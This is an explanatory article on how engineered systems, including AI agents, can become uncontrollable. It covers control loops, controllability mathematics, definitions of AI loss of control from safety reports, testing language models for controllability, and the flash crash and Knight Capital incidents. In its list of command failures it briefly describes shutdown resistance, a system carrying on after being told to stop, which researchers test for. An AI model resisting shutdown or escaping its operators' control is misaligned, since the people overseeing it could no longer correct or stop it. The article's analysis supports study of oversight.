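# Why autonomous systems become uncontrollable: control signals, off-switches and loss of control in engineered systems

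## What it means to control a machine, and to lose control of it

An autonomous system is a machine, or a group of machines, that chooses some of its own actions from local information without waiting for a command each time. A heating system does this to a small extent, and driverless vehicles, electricity grids with automatic protection and AI agents (programs in which an AI model plans steps and carries them out through tools, accounts and code) do it much more. The people who run such systems can still redirect them by sending commands, called control signals, such as a changed setting, a new order or the press of a stop button. Sometimes these signals stop having their intended effect and the system carries on. Engineers, lawmakers and AI researchers all call this losing control, though they mean rather different things by it.

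### The control loop

To an engineer, controlling a system means adjusting an input so that an output behaves in a chosen way. Control systems usually do this in a loop. A sensor measures the state of the system, a controller compares the measurement with a target and selects a response, and an actuator applies the response to the controlled process, which is whatever the system is supposed to keep in order. Then the sensor measures again. A disturbance is anything from outside that pushes the process off its target.

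*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an office thermostat set to 20°C, give or take two degrees, throughout its account of control. The thermometer is the sensor, the switch in the thermostat is the controller, the heater is the actuator and the air in the room is the process. Cold weather and open windows are disturbances. When the room falls to 18°C, the switch closes and the heater runs; at 22°C, the switch opens again. The loop responds to the gap between the actual and set temperatures, whatever caused it.

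A heater can control a room's temperature only within limits. Suppose that at full power it can keep the room 30 degrees warmer than the air outside. When it is −10°C outside, that is just enough to hold the room at 20°C. In a blizzard at −20°C, the room settles at 10°C, even though every part is working and the command is correct. Chin and colleagues use the blizzard to explain the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. Under this law, a controller needs a range of responses that matches the range of disturbances it will meet. Even a powerful heater fails if the thermometer takes only one reading a year, or if the installer has capped the heater at half its output.

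Another of their examples is a delivery company that wants its parcels to arrive on time at a tolerable cost. Its sensors are tracking reports and delivery scans, its controller is the dispatch office, its disturbances are storms and closed roads, and its actuators are vans with drivers. Unlike a heater, each driver runs a separate control loop, watching the road and braking or changing lanes from second to second, while the office may revise its plans once an hour. The company assigns routes, sets rules and pays bonuses, and each driver (or each van's software, if the fleet is driverless) works out the rest.

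So the company can control its deliveries without controlling its vans. Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd moving a flock with a dog, without ever controlling every sheep. This is mostly a strength, since a driver can get around a blocked street the office doesn't know about. But a driver who is free to handle surprises is also free to do things the company doesn't want. The company can't easily separate the two, because tighter rules that prevent unwanted actions also take away responses drivers may need.

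The bigger change comes from the vans acting on one another. In the office, the next temperature depends on the present temperature *x*, the command *u* and the disturbance *d*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *u*(*t*), *d*(*t*))

For van *i* in a fleet there is a further term, the states of all its neighbours *j*:

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ(*t*), *u*ᵢ(*t*), *d*ᵢ(*t*), {*x*ⱼ(*t*)})

From inside one van the neighbours look like more weather, except that weather does not react to what the van does. Suppose the dispatcher closes a road and tells thirty vans to find another way. Each picks the fastest detour, which is the same detour, and they jam it. Each then sees the jam and switches to the second fastest. The order reached every van and every van obeyed it, and the fleet is now travelling from one traffic jam to the next. What a command does has come to depend on what all the other parts were doing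 when it arrived, so testing it on one van tells the dispatcher little about the fleet. (Whether the available commands can steer the whole collection at all is a question with an exact mathematical form, which engineers call controllability.)

A system with only two parts can go wrong even when neither part is faulty. Suppose an open-plan office has two thermostats, one that turns on the heating whenever the air is below 22°C and one that turns on the cooling whenever it is above 19°C. Between those temperatures, the heating and cooling both run all day.

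Safety engineers have a method for cases like this, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, or STAMP. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within its safety constraints, whether or not any part has broken. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the method to systems that contain AI. They use its four kinds of unsafe control action. A driver, for example, may fail to brake when necessary, brake when there is no need, brake at the wrong moment, or hold the brake for too long or too short a time. They expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to fix where a person supervises an AI system that works much faster. Their detailed analysis covers human controllers and one process containing AI. It leaves out the effects of AI agents on each other, so it would not cover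 how the thirty vans affect one another.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large survey of the evidence, describes the same structure in AI agents. A lead agent splits a research question among several subagents, and an error by one of them can spread to the rest. Agents that share an underlying model may also fail in the same way at the same time. The report, published in February 2026, describes the evidence from deployed systems as still limited.

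### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the comfortable assumption of his day that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. He argued that they can lose this ability if the machine acts quickly and they lack information, even if it is neither hostile nor cleverer than they are.

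He pointed out that stopping a machine is itself a feedback action. Somebody has to see what the machine is doing, understand it and then act, and the machine may have finished by then. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he can no longer sense where his limbs are. An operator with a perfect off-switch but no timely information has much the same problem, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

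Wiener gave several examples of people responding too late. A driver reacts after the car has hit the wall. The sorcerer's apprentice might drown before he finds the spell that stops the broom. A factory owner sets his plant to make as many bottles as possible and goes bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is the most instructive example because nothing in it needs to happen quickly. The owner could have halted production at any time in those six months, but he didn't know he should. Wiener concluded that if a machine's action is so fast and irrevocable that nobody can interfere once it has started, its users had better be sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want.

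Wiener's evidence about learning machines is weaker. Checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning, and Wiener took this to mean that the programs had escaped their makers' "completely effective control". The programmers had lost the ability to foresee the programs' moves and outplay them, but they could presumably still switch the computer off. Wiener used "control" for both abilities, and later writers have continued to disagree about what the word covers.

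### What counts as losing control

The narrowest definitions come from people concerned with disasters involving advanced AI. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* defined loss of control as general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps that phrase, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* replaces it with the requirement that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

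The older wording, "no clear path", describes what the rescuers know, while "impossible", in the newer wording, describes whether control can in fact be recovered. A team that has not yet found a way to regain control meets the older definition but may well not meet the newer one. The newer wording also covers cases where people do recover control, but at ruinous expense. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on this division between costly and impossible recovery. It defends the narrow definition on the practical ground that catastrophes need a different kind of response, and a different urgency, from other failures.

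That definition excludes a lot. The 2026 report covers today's unreliable AI behaviour separately, and its chapter on loss of control leaves out passive loss, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. The Singapore document includes passive loss in its definition.

Other definitions don't require the loss of control to be permanent. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for an American think tank, sets the threshold at the point where an operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. The broadest definition is in a bill that US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Its loss-of-control scenarios include an AI system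 that behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, would cover a chatbot that answers in French when asked for English.

Older industries do not share a definition of loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that the term can mean a departure from the intended flight path in aviation, a swerve away from the driver's intended path in cars, and either a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source in the nuclear industry. The paper instead proposes three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" is harmful but fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, up to human extinction.

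Chin and colleagues object that most of this literature describes losing control without first defining control. They define being in control as setting goals that one could plausibly attain and then attaining them reliably through one's own actions. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it comes whatever anyone does. Control requires four things: the ability to set and change goals, a working control loop, enough variety of responses to handle disturbances, and subsystems whose goals fit those of the whole. If any of these fails, some control is lost, so partial losses have long occurred without superhuman machines. People can also lose control without an AI system gaining it. In one of the paper's examples, a court is swamped with fake evidence that people have made with AI.

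One objection is that this definition is too broad, since a firm that misses its sales target has also lost some control. Chin and colleagues partly answer this by always asking who has lost control, and at what level. A delivery company with one van in a ditch has lost control of a route but not of its deliveries. The broad definition still doesn't provide a threshold for sounding an alarm, so narrower definitions are better for emergency planning. The broad one is more useful for finding causes because it includes small failures, and a large failure may begin the same way.

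For engineered systems, the most useful sense of losing control is a middle one, close to the European one, in which the people responsible for a system can no longer direct or stop it. This distinguishes loss of control from a malfunction. If a van's navigation software picks the wrong street, the driver can still turn round because the controls work. If the van hits ice and the wheel and brake have no effect for two seconds until the tyres grip again, the driver has temporarily lost control. When a weather balloon breaks its tether, the loss of control is lasting.

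How long a loss of control lasts is separate from how much harm it does. The skid may kill someone, while the balloon will probably hurt nobody. Stix and colleagues measure severity and persistence on separate axes, but their three categories mostly combine the two, so a space probe that falls silent forever and harms no one doesn't fit naturally into any of them. A driver in the middle of a skid also cannot tell which kind of loss it will be.

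### How a command can fail

Even when an operator knows what the system should do and gives the right command, the command can fail in at least seven ways. These failures have different remedies, so a stronger brake, for example, does not help if the command never reaches the system.

- It does not reach every part. A teacher calls the class in from the playground, and the children behind the shed do not hear.
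- It comes too late. A cook turns down the heat when the milk is already over the rim.
- Something overpowers it. A walker hauls on the lead and the dog, which is heavier, keeps going.
- It loses its control channel, meaning the links, software and power that carry commands and readings. The batteries in the remote run out and the television plays on.
- It leads to no safe state, a condition in which people can leave the system without harm following. A driver who switches off the engine in the fast lane comes to rest in about the worst place available.
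- It stops only some of the copies. Someone deletes an embarrassing photograph from one phone, and forty friends still have it on theirs.
- It meets resistance. A child puts the light out when told to, and goes on reading under the blanket with a torch. Of the seven, only this one needs a system with some reason to carry on, and AI researchers who test for it call it shutdown resistance.

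## Whether a command can reach every part: the mathematics of controllability

A dispatcher can send the same order to all thirty of her vans and still be unable to put each van where she wants it, because one message would have to produce thirty different results. Control theory has an exact test for whether that is possible. A system is "controllable", in the strict sense that goes back to the engineer Rudolf Kalman in the early 1960s, if some choice of inputs can drive it from any state to any other in finite time.

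### Kalman's test

The usual starting point is a linear model:

*x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu*

Here *x* is a list of numbers describing the state, one for each component, and *x*′ is how fast they are changing. The list *u* holds the commands. The table *A* gives each component's effect on itself and on the others, and the table *B* shows which components each command acts on and how strongly. Real systems are rarely linear, but *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) defends the model as a first step, because many systems behave almost linearly near a resting point.

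Take two rooms that share one heating dial. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be how much warmer each room is than the air outside, and let *u* be the heat that the dial sends to each of them (negative for cooling). The rooms lose heat at rates *a* and *b*:

*x*₁′ = −*a* *x*₁ + *u*

*x*₂′ = −*b* *x*₂ + *u*

Kalman's test for a system of *N* components is to write the columns *B*, *AB*, *A*²*B* and so on up to *A*ᴺ⁻¹*B* side by side and count the independent directions among them. The system is controllable if and only if this count, called the rank, is *N*. *B* is the direction in which a command immediately pushes the state. *AB* is the direction of that push after the components have acted on it once, and each later column follows it one step further. Every effect a command can have is a combination of these directions, so if they don't fill the whole space of states, some states are out of reach of any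 command.

For the two rooms, *B* is (1, 1) and *AB* is (−*a*, −*b*). These point in different directions as long as *a* and *b* differ, so the rank is 2 and the rooms are controllable. If *a* = *b*, the second column is just a multiple of the first and the rank is 1. Subtracting one equation from the other shows what has gone wrong. The command *u* cancels, and the difference *d* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ obeys

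*d*′ = −*a* *d*, so *d*(*t*) = *d*(0) *e*⁻ᵃᵗ

The dial's setting does not appear in that equation. The two rooms together are not controllable, although either one would be if the dial controlled only that room.

How much this matters depends on the sign of *a*. If *a* is positive, as it is for any room that leaks heat, the difference fades by itself. Engineers call a system stabilisable when everything the commands cannot steer dies out in this way. A shared off-switch works well on such a system. Turning the dial to zero lets both rooms drift to the outside temperature, even though the system fails the rank test.

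If *a* is negative, the difference grows, as it does for balanced sticks but not for rooms. Liu and Barabási use a stick balanced on a palm as a standard example of a controllable system. For small tilts, the position *x* of its top follows *x*″ = (*g*/*L*)(*x* − *u*), where *u* is the position of the hand, *L* is the length of the stick and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If two sticks of equal length stand on the same palm, subtracting one equation from the other eliminates *u* again, and a small difference between the sticks will generally grow until at least one falls. In theory, the hand could keep two sticks of different lengths balanced.

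Engineers often make *a* = *b* on purpose, although mathematicians tend to treat it as an unlikely coincidence. A manufacturer does this by shipping ten thousand copies of one machine, all receiving commands over one broadcast channel. That channel may still be able to stop them all, if each machine settles when commanded to, but it can't make any of them do something different from the rest.

### When the parts are almost alike

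If *a* and *b* differ even slightly, the rooms pass Kalman's test. But the difference between them now obeys

*d*′ = −*a* *d* + (*b* − *a*) *x*₂

so the dial affects it only through *x*₂, multiplied by the gap between the two rates. When the gap is small, the operator has to heat or cool both rooms enormously to get a little difference out of them.

Control theorists measure this effort as control energy, which is the square of the input added up over time and need not match the fuel used. Suppose *a* = 1, both rooms start at the outside temperature, and the operator wants the first room half a degree above it and the second half a degree below. With unlimited time, the least energy required is 25.5 if *b* = 2, about 925 if *b* = 1.1, and about 81,000 if *b* = 1.01. Each further tenfold cut in the gap between *a* and *b* multiplies the energy by roughly a hundred, and at *a* = *b* no amount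 of energy can produce those temperatures.

Yan, Ren and colleagues (2012), in *Controlling complex networks*, found the same in networks that an operator drives through a single node, where steering the other nodes separately takes more energy the more alike they are. Choosing the best-connected node as the entry point can increase the energy needed, because it tends to make the other nodes more alike. Shorter deadlines also require more energy. In one simulated network of 20 nodes, the energy needed to reach the hardest targets rose, for short deadlines, with roughly the 36th power of the reduction in time, so halving the deadline would multiply the energy by about 69 billion.

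### Counting the signals a network needs

For a power grid or a cell, nobody knows all the numbers in *A*. Engineers often have only a map of which components affect which. In 1974 the control theorist C.-T. Lin showed that such a map can be enough to judge controllability. A system is structurally controllable if some choice of strengths for its links passes Kalman's test, and in that case almost every choice does. A system is not structurally controllable if no path leads from the commands to some node, or if some group of nodes has fewer nodes acting on it than it has members. Liu and Barabási describe the second case as having more subordinates than superiors.

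Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, turned Lin's theorem into a way of counting driver nodes, the nodes that need a separate signal of their own if the operator is to control the whole network. The method is to pick out as many links as possible such that no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Such a set is a maximum matching. A node at the receiving end of a chosen link already has something to steer it, and every other node needs its own signal. If the matching contains |*M*\*| links, the number of drivers is

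*N*_D = max(*N* − |*M*\*|, 1)

If four clerks pass a note down a line, all three links between them can be in the matching, so one driver, the first clerk, is enough. If one boss instructs three clerks directly, all three links start at the boss, so only one can be in the matching, and 4 − 1 = 3 nodes need their own signals. The boss alone cannot set two clerks independently, for the same reason that one dial cannot steer two identical rooms independently.

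The count is quick to compute even for very large networks, where trying every possible set of drivers would be hopeless. Liu and colleagues applied it to 37 real ones, including these:

| Network | Nodes | Share needing their own signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gene regulation in yeast (larger map) | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Web pages at nd.edu | 325,729 | 67.7% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Electronic circuit (s838) | 512 | 23.2% |
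| Mobile-phone contacts | 36,595 | 20.4% |
| Consulting firm | 46 | 4.3% |
| Manufacturing firm | 77 | 1.3% |

Sparse networks with a few very well-connected nodes needed the most drivers, and most of the drivers were not the well-connected nodes. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the links but kept each node's number of links the same, the number of drivers usually changed little.

The last row means that one person could in principle steer a firm of 77 people into any state, which is hard to believe. Biologists objected to the first row. In *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, Müller and Schuppert (2011) pointed out that laboratories were already turning one type of cell into another by adding between one and five regulatory proteins, in cells with about 30,000 genes. Liu and colleagues replied that reprogramming only moves a cell from one stable condition to another, which is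 far less demanding than being able to reach every conceivable state. They also conceded that the high figure came partly from incomplete maps, and estimated that with ten times as many known links it would fall from about 80% to about 11%.

Their reply also matters for off-switches, because full controllability means being able to reach every state, while stopping a machine requires reaching only one. For example, the boss who cannot control three clerks independently can still send all three home.

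### Why the count is fragile

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) raised a more damaging objection in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*. The 2011 count assumes that a node left alone stays exactly as it is, unless the map shows a link from the node to itself. Most real components change when left alone. Proteins decay, neurons return to their resting rate and rooms cool down. If every node does this, every node gets a link to itself. These links form a complete matching, so the number of drivers is one for any network.

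The first proof extends the two-room example to more rooms. If a single command is connected to every node, all the links between nodes are deleted, and each node has a different decay rate, the network passes Kalman's test. By Lin's theorem, almost every version of the original network then passes too. With a command connected to every node, the Texas grid needs one signal instead of almost 1,600 separate ones.

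Cowan and colleagues don't believe that answer either. They call it neither reasonable nor practical, and conclude that engineers should stop asking whether a system is controllable and ask whether it is almost uncontrollable. There are two further catches. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) points out that in this solution the one signal has to be connected to every node, so the operator saves on signals but not on wiring. (A second proof by Cowan and colleagues reduces the wiring to a set of nodes from which all the others lie downstream.)

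Reaching a state is easier than staying there. With the dial fixed at *u*, the rooms settle at *u*/*a* and *u*/*b* above the outside temperature, so the ratio between these two values is always the same. An operator could vary the dial to bring the rooms to 18 and 21 degrees at the same moment, but could not keep them there. Cowan and colleagues note that holding several quantities at chosen values requires at least as many independent inputs as there are quantities.

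### Controllable on paper

A modelling choice can therefore change the number of drivers from thousands to one. The energy needed for control is a better guide. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) gives a simple example, a chain of *n* nodes in which each link halves the signal. One command at the top controls the chain in Kalman's sense, but moving the last node by one unit takes an input of 2ⁿ⁻¹ and an energy of 4ⁿ⁻¹. For ten nodes the energy is about 262,000, and for twenty it is about 275 billion.

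Researchers have proved that, in stable networks whose links work equally in both directions, the energy needed for control grows exponentially with the size of the network if the number of controlled nodes stays fixed. If that number grows in proportion to the network, some networks need no more energy as they get bigger. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) reports that most of the real networks it tested were structurally controllable but needed enormous energy, and recommends adding control signals along the longest chains.

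In *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, Sun and Motter (2013) tried to compute control inputs for random networks that all satisfied Kalman's condition with a single driver. They calculated the command that used the least energy to reach a given target, then checked whether it brought the network within a millionth of that target. With few drivers it always failed. Once drivers made up about 20% of the nodes, the success rate began to rise steeply from zero to nearly one, and it rose faster in larger networks. Greater numerical precision would help only a little, because the precision required grows exponentially as drivers are removed.

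They also found that the energy is so large because the commands take the system on huge detours. With drivers at 15% of the nodes, the average path to a target 0.01 units away was about 100,000 units long. The linear model is a good approximation only near the starting point, so a plan that is correct for it can take the real system far outside the region where the plan is valid. *Networkcontrology* (2015) draws the strong conclusion that control of an imagined linear network is no guide to control of the real one, even when the two have the same links. The linear model can also be wrong in the other direction, because some nonlinear systems are controllable although their linear versions are not.

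In these simulations, networks with and without self-links both needed many inputs, so the dispute over self-links made little practical difference. Requiring fewer nodes to reach a chosen state helps much more. *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016) reports that the energy needed falls exponentially as the number of these nodes decreases.

### Variety and observation

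If someone opens a window in one of the two rooms, the operator can either turn up the dial and overheat the other room, or leave it alone and let the first room get too cold. This is another example of Ashby's law of requisite variety, which in its simplest form compares the number of possible disturbances with the number of available responses. Suppose a disturbance can take twelve forms, and any single response to them would give twelve different results. A controller with four responses can reduce the twelve results to three at best, and it would need twelve responses to get the same result every time. A broadcast command can reach many parts but has very little variety, because at each moment the operator can make only one choice for all of them.

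The operator also needs to know what is happening. A system is observable if its outputs over time are enough to work out its internal state, and the mathematics mirrors that of controllability. Suppose the building's only instrument shows *x*₁ + *x*₂. If the rooms lose heat at different rates, the operator can work out how warm each one was from the way the total falls. If they lose heat at the same rate (*a* = *b*), one hot room and one cold one give the same readings as two lukewarm ones. The operator can't work out the differences between identical parts from a shared gauge, just as a shared command can't control those differences. Cowan and colleagues add that if a system is almost unobservable, any controller relying on estimates of its state will have very little margin before it becomes unstable.

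### What the theorems leave out

Kalman's test assumes that *u* can be arbitrarily large, but every real device saturates at some limit, as the office heater did in the blizzard. This limit only narrows the range of reachable states for a component that settles by itself, but it creates a point of no return for one that runs away. If *x*′ = *cx* + *u* with *c* positive, and the strongest available command is *U*, then once *x* exceeds *U*/*c*, no available command can stop it from growing. The component passes Kalman's test whether or not *x* has crossed that threshold. The test also assumes that commands act immediately, but delay can make an otherwise stable control loop unstable.

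*A* and *B* are also fixed in this model, so the same command always has the same effect. But people and learning machines change how they respond to commands with experience. If a dispatcher marks every job urgent, her drivers learn within a week or so to ignore the word, and the entry in *B* for "urgent" falls to nearly zero even though the radio still works. Predicting what a command will do to components that learn therefore requires knowing which commands they have already received. The prediction is harder still if the components have goals that the command would frustrate.

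The theorems are still useful. If a system fails Kalman's test in a fair model of its normal operation, it has a real defect that a stronger signal will not fix. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the system can be controlled in practice.

### Testing AI models for controllability

Nobody can write down a useful *A* and *B* for a large language model. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a project from Apple and two universities, therefore tests such models through their inputs and outputs. It treats a conversation as a control process. The state is the text or image the model has produced, the inputs are the user's prompts, and a fixed measurement turns each output into a number or a category, such as its length or formality. An output value is reachable from a given opening if some sequence of prompts produces it. The model is controllable over a set of values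 if every value in the set is reachable from every opening.

Trying every prompt is impossible, so they sample. They divide the possible measurements into *N* bins and choose a probability *p* below which they will ignore a bin, and a tolerated risk of error *δ*. They then need at least

*m* = max(*N*, log(*δ*/*N*) / log(1 − *p*))

independent samples. With ten bins, *p* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.05, that comes to 104 conversations from one opening. If a bin is still empty after that, one can be 95% confident that prompts of the kind sampled lead to it less than one time in twenty. Repeating this from many openings, and keeping only the values that all of them can reach, gives an estimate of what is controllable.

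The method requires no knowledge of how the model works and assumes only that the measured quantity has limits. Cheng and colleagues found that language models and image generators were seldom controllable even on simple tasks, and that the results varied greatly with the model, the task and the set-up. But the guarantee covers only the prompts they drew from. An empty bin suggests that ordinary users won't reliably get what they ask for, but it is poor evidence that the model *cannot* produce something dangerous, because someone who finds the right unusual prompt may reach that bin easily.

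The experiments tested single models. One could treat a group of AI agents as one opaque system in the same way, but each added agent would multiply the number of bins. If six agents have ten possible measurements each, the group has a million joint states, and the formula requires at least a million runs from each starting point.

### Yampolskiy's argument

In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) makes the far broader claim that no method can fully control advanced AI. He defines the problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He starts, reasonably, from the observation that computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, and that nobody has proved this one is. He then takes the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and argues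 that partial safety doesn't exist where human extinction is possible. He concludes that the best anyone can achieve is safer AI, which he considers insufficient.

The lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't prove that it is impossible, and Yampolskiy accepts that he has to show the impossibility separately. His choice of the worst case is a bigger problem. As he says, a solution for the hardest case would probably work for easier ones, but an impossibility proof for the hardest case doesn't rule out control in easier ones. Similarly, no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. Yampolskiy grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable, and he leaves the cases in between to later work.

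Yampolskiy's argument also depends heavily on the demand for complete safety. No aircraft or power station meets that demand, so a proof that AI cannot meet it either would not distinguish AI from machines that people already run and stop. He answers that the stakes are different, and for a machine that could kill everyone he has a point. But that is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and it doesn't show that the machine is uncontrollable in Kalman's or any other engineering sense.

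He also sets aside groups of AI systems, arguing that several are harder to make safe than one, so if one can't be made safe, a group can't be either. The two rooms support the premise, since each was controllable until it had to share a dial. But the conclusion doesn't always follow, because in a network, a node that no command can reach becomes controllable once somebody links it to a node that a command does reach.

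## Commands that come too late: delay, machine speed and the human operator

No real control loop acts as immediately as Kalman's test assumes. Sensors take time to measure, messages to travel and people to think, so a command that was right for the system's earlier state can push it the wrong way by the time it arrives.

### How delay turns a correction into a disturbance

Take a shower with a long pipe between the tap and the shower head. Let *x* be how many degrees too hot the water is as it leaves the tap. The water takes *T* seconds to travel through the pipe, so at time *t* the bather feels the error from *T* seconds earlier. She turns the tap in proportion to what she feels:

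*x*′(*t*) = −*k* *x*(*t* − *T*)

The number *k* is how strongly she reacts. If *k* is 0.5 per second, water that feels 10 degrees too hot makes her cool the mix by 5 degrees per second. If there were no pipe to delay the water, the error would halve every 1.4 seconds and she would soon be comfortable.

With the pipe, she still feels hot water after the mix at the tap has reached the right temperature, so she goes on turning. Then cold water arrives and she turns the tap back, again for too long. To find out whether these swings die away, engineers look for the borderline case, a swing that neither grows nor shrinks. Putting *x* = cos *ωt* into the equation gives

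*ω* sin *ωt* = *k* cos(*ωt* − *ωT*)

The two sides match at every moment only if *ω* = *k* and *ωT* = π/2. The swings therefore die away if *kT* is below π/2 and grow if it is above. For *k* = 0.5, the limit is a delay of about 3.1 seconds. If the delay is four seconds, the swings nearly double in size every 15 seconds until the tap will turn no further, even though the bather always reacts sensibly to the water she feels.

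She can fix the problem by reacting more gently. With a ten-second pipe, *k* has to stay below about 0.16 per second. But a gentle controller is also slow to correct new disturbances, such as a neighbour turning on a washing machine. And gentleness doesn't help much when an error grows by itself. Suppose an uncorrected error grows at a rate *c*, so that with correction *x*′(*t*) = *c* *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − *T*). Once *cT* reaches 1, no choice of *k* will stabilise the process. A controller of this simple kind has to respond before an uncorrected error reaches about 2.7 times its original size. One that can predict where the process is heading can tolerate a longer delay, but only as far as its predictions are accurate.

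*T* is the total delay around the loop, including the time it takes someone to notice a problem. In Wiener's example of the bottle factory, noticing took six months.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets are a good place to study delay because exchanges record the time of every trade. Staff of the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the afternoon of May 6, 2010 in the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Share indices had already fallen more than 4% that day when they dropped another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast.

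It began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m., when buyers were already growing scarce, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program was a control loop that used volume as its sensor reading, which is sensible on an ordinary day because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers.

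The first buyers that afternoon included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They soon began reselling the contracts, largely to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Every resale counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster even though hardly any real buyers were left. Meanwhile, other traders were buying cheap futures and selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

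*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used the exchange's records of who traded with whom, and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When a price was about to move, their machines took the last contracts available at the old price before slower traders could. On a calm day this speeds up price changes by a few milliseconds, but on 6 May it took the remaining buy orders when other traders urgently needed them.

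By 2:45:28 there were offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, and the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell had widened from a quarter of a point to 6.5 points. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to see a light and press a button.

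An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, according to the IFM (2011), a finance education institute, but the exchange executed no trades. When trading resumed, the gap was back to a quarter of a point, and the price climbed by more than 40 points. The E-mini had lost 5.1% in 13 minutes, and it gained 6.4% in the next 23.

One event can't prove that the pause caused the whole recovery. The fund's program seems not to have been the deciding factor, because it kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising. Kirilenko and colleagues think the pause helped because it stopped traders from racing each other and gave buyers time to come back, and they recommend more pauses of the same kind.

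But this pause covered only one product on one exchange. Many shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. An advisory committee to the regulators agreed that the pause had worked well that day, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported the committee's warning that five seconds might be too short if major news were driving the market.

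### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the stockbroker Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop its own software and lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight had a program that took customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders for the exchanges. Knight stopped using one of its features, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code in the program. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again.

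In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading scheme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July a technician copied the new code onto Knight's eight servers, a few at a time, but missed one, and nobody checked. The same flag now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg, without its counter, on the eighth.

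From 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled". These could have served as a warning, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to send child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but could not pass this on to the server.

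Senior staff at Knight almost immediately saw large holdings building up. The account where they appeared had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop anything. The monitoring screen displayed no limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also couldn't show where the trades were coming from. Knight had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group, but not for this program.

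So the engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. They tried a common repair, undoing the latest change, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power Peg, which was still on those servers, then began to run there as well.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 customer orders had turned into about 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. The firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares without owning them. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price had moved by over 10%.

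Knight's machines carried out the repair perfectly well. It failed because the engineers were wrong about which servers were healthy, and the bather in the shower makes a similar mistake when she turns the tap for water that has already changed. They could also have disconnected the program first and looked for the cause afterwards. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do so. (It also found that a second person checking the installation might have prevented the whole affair.)

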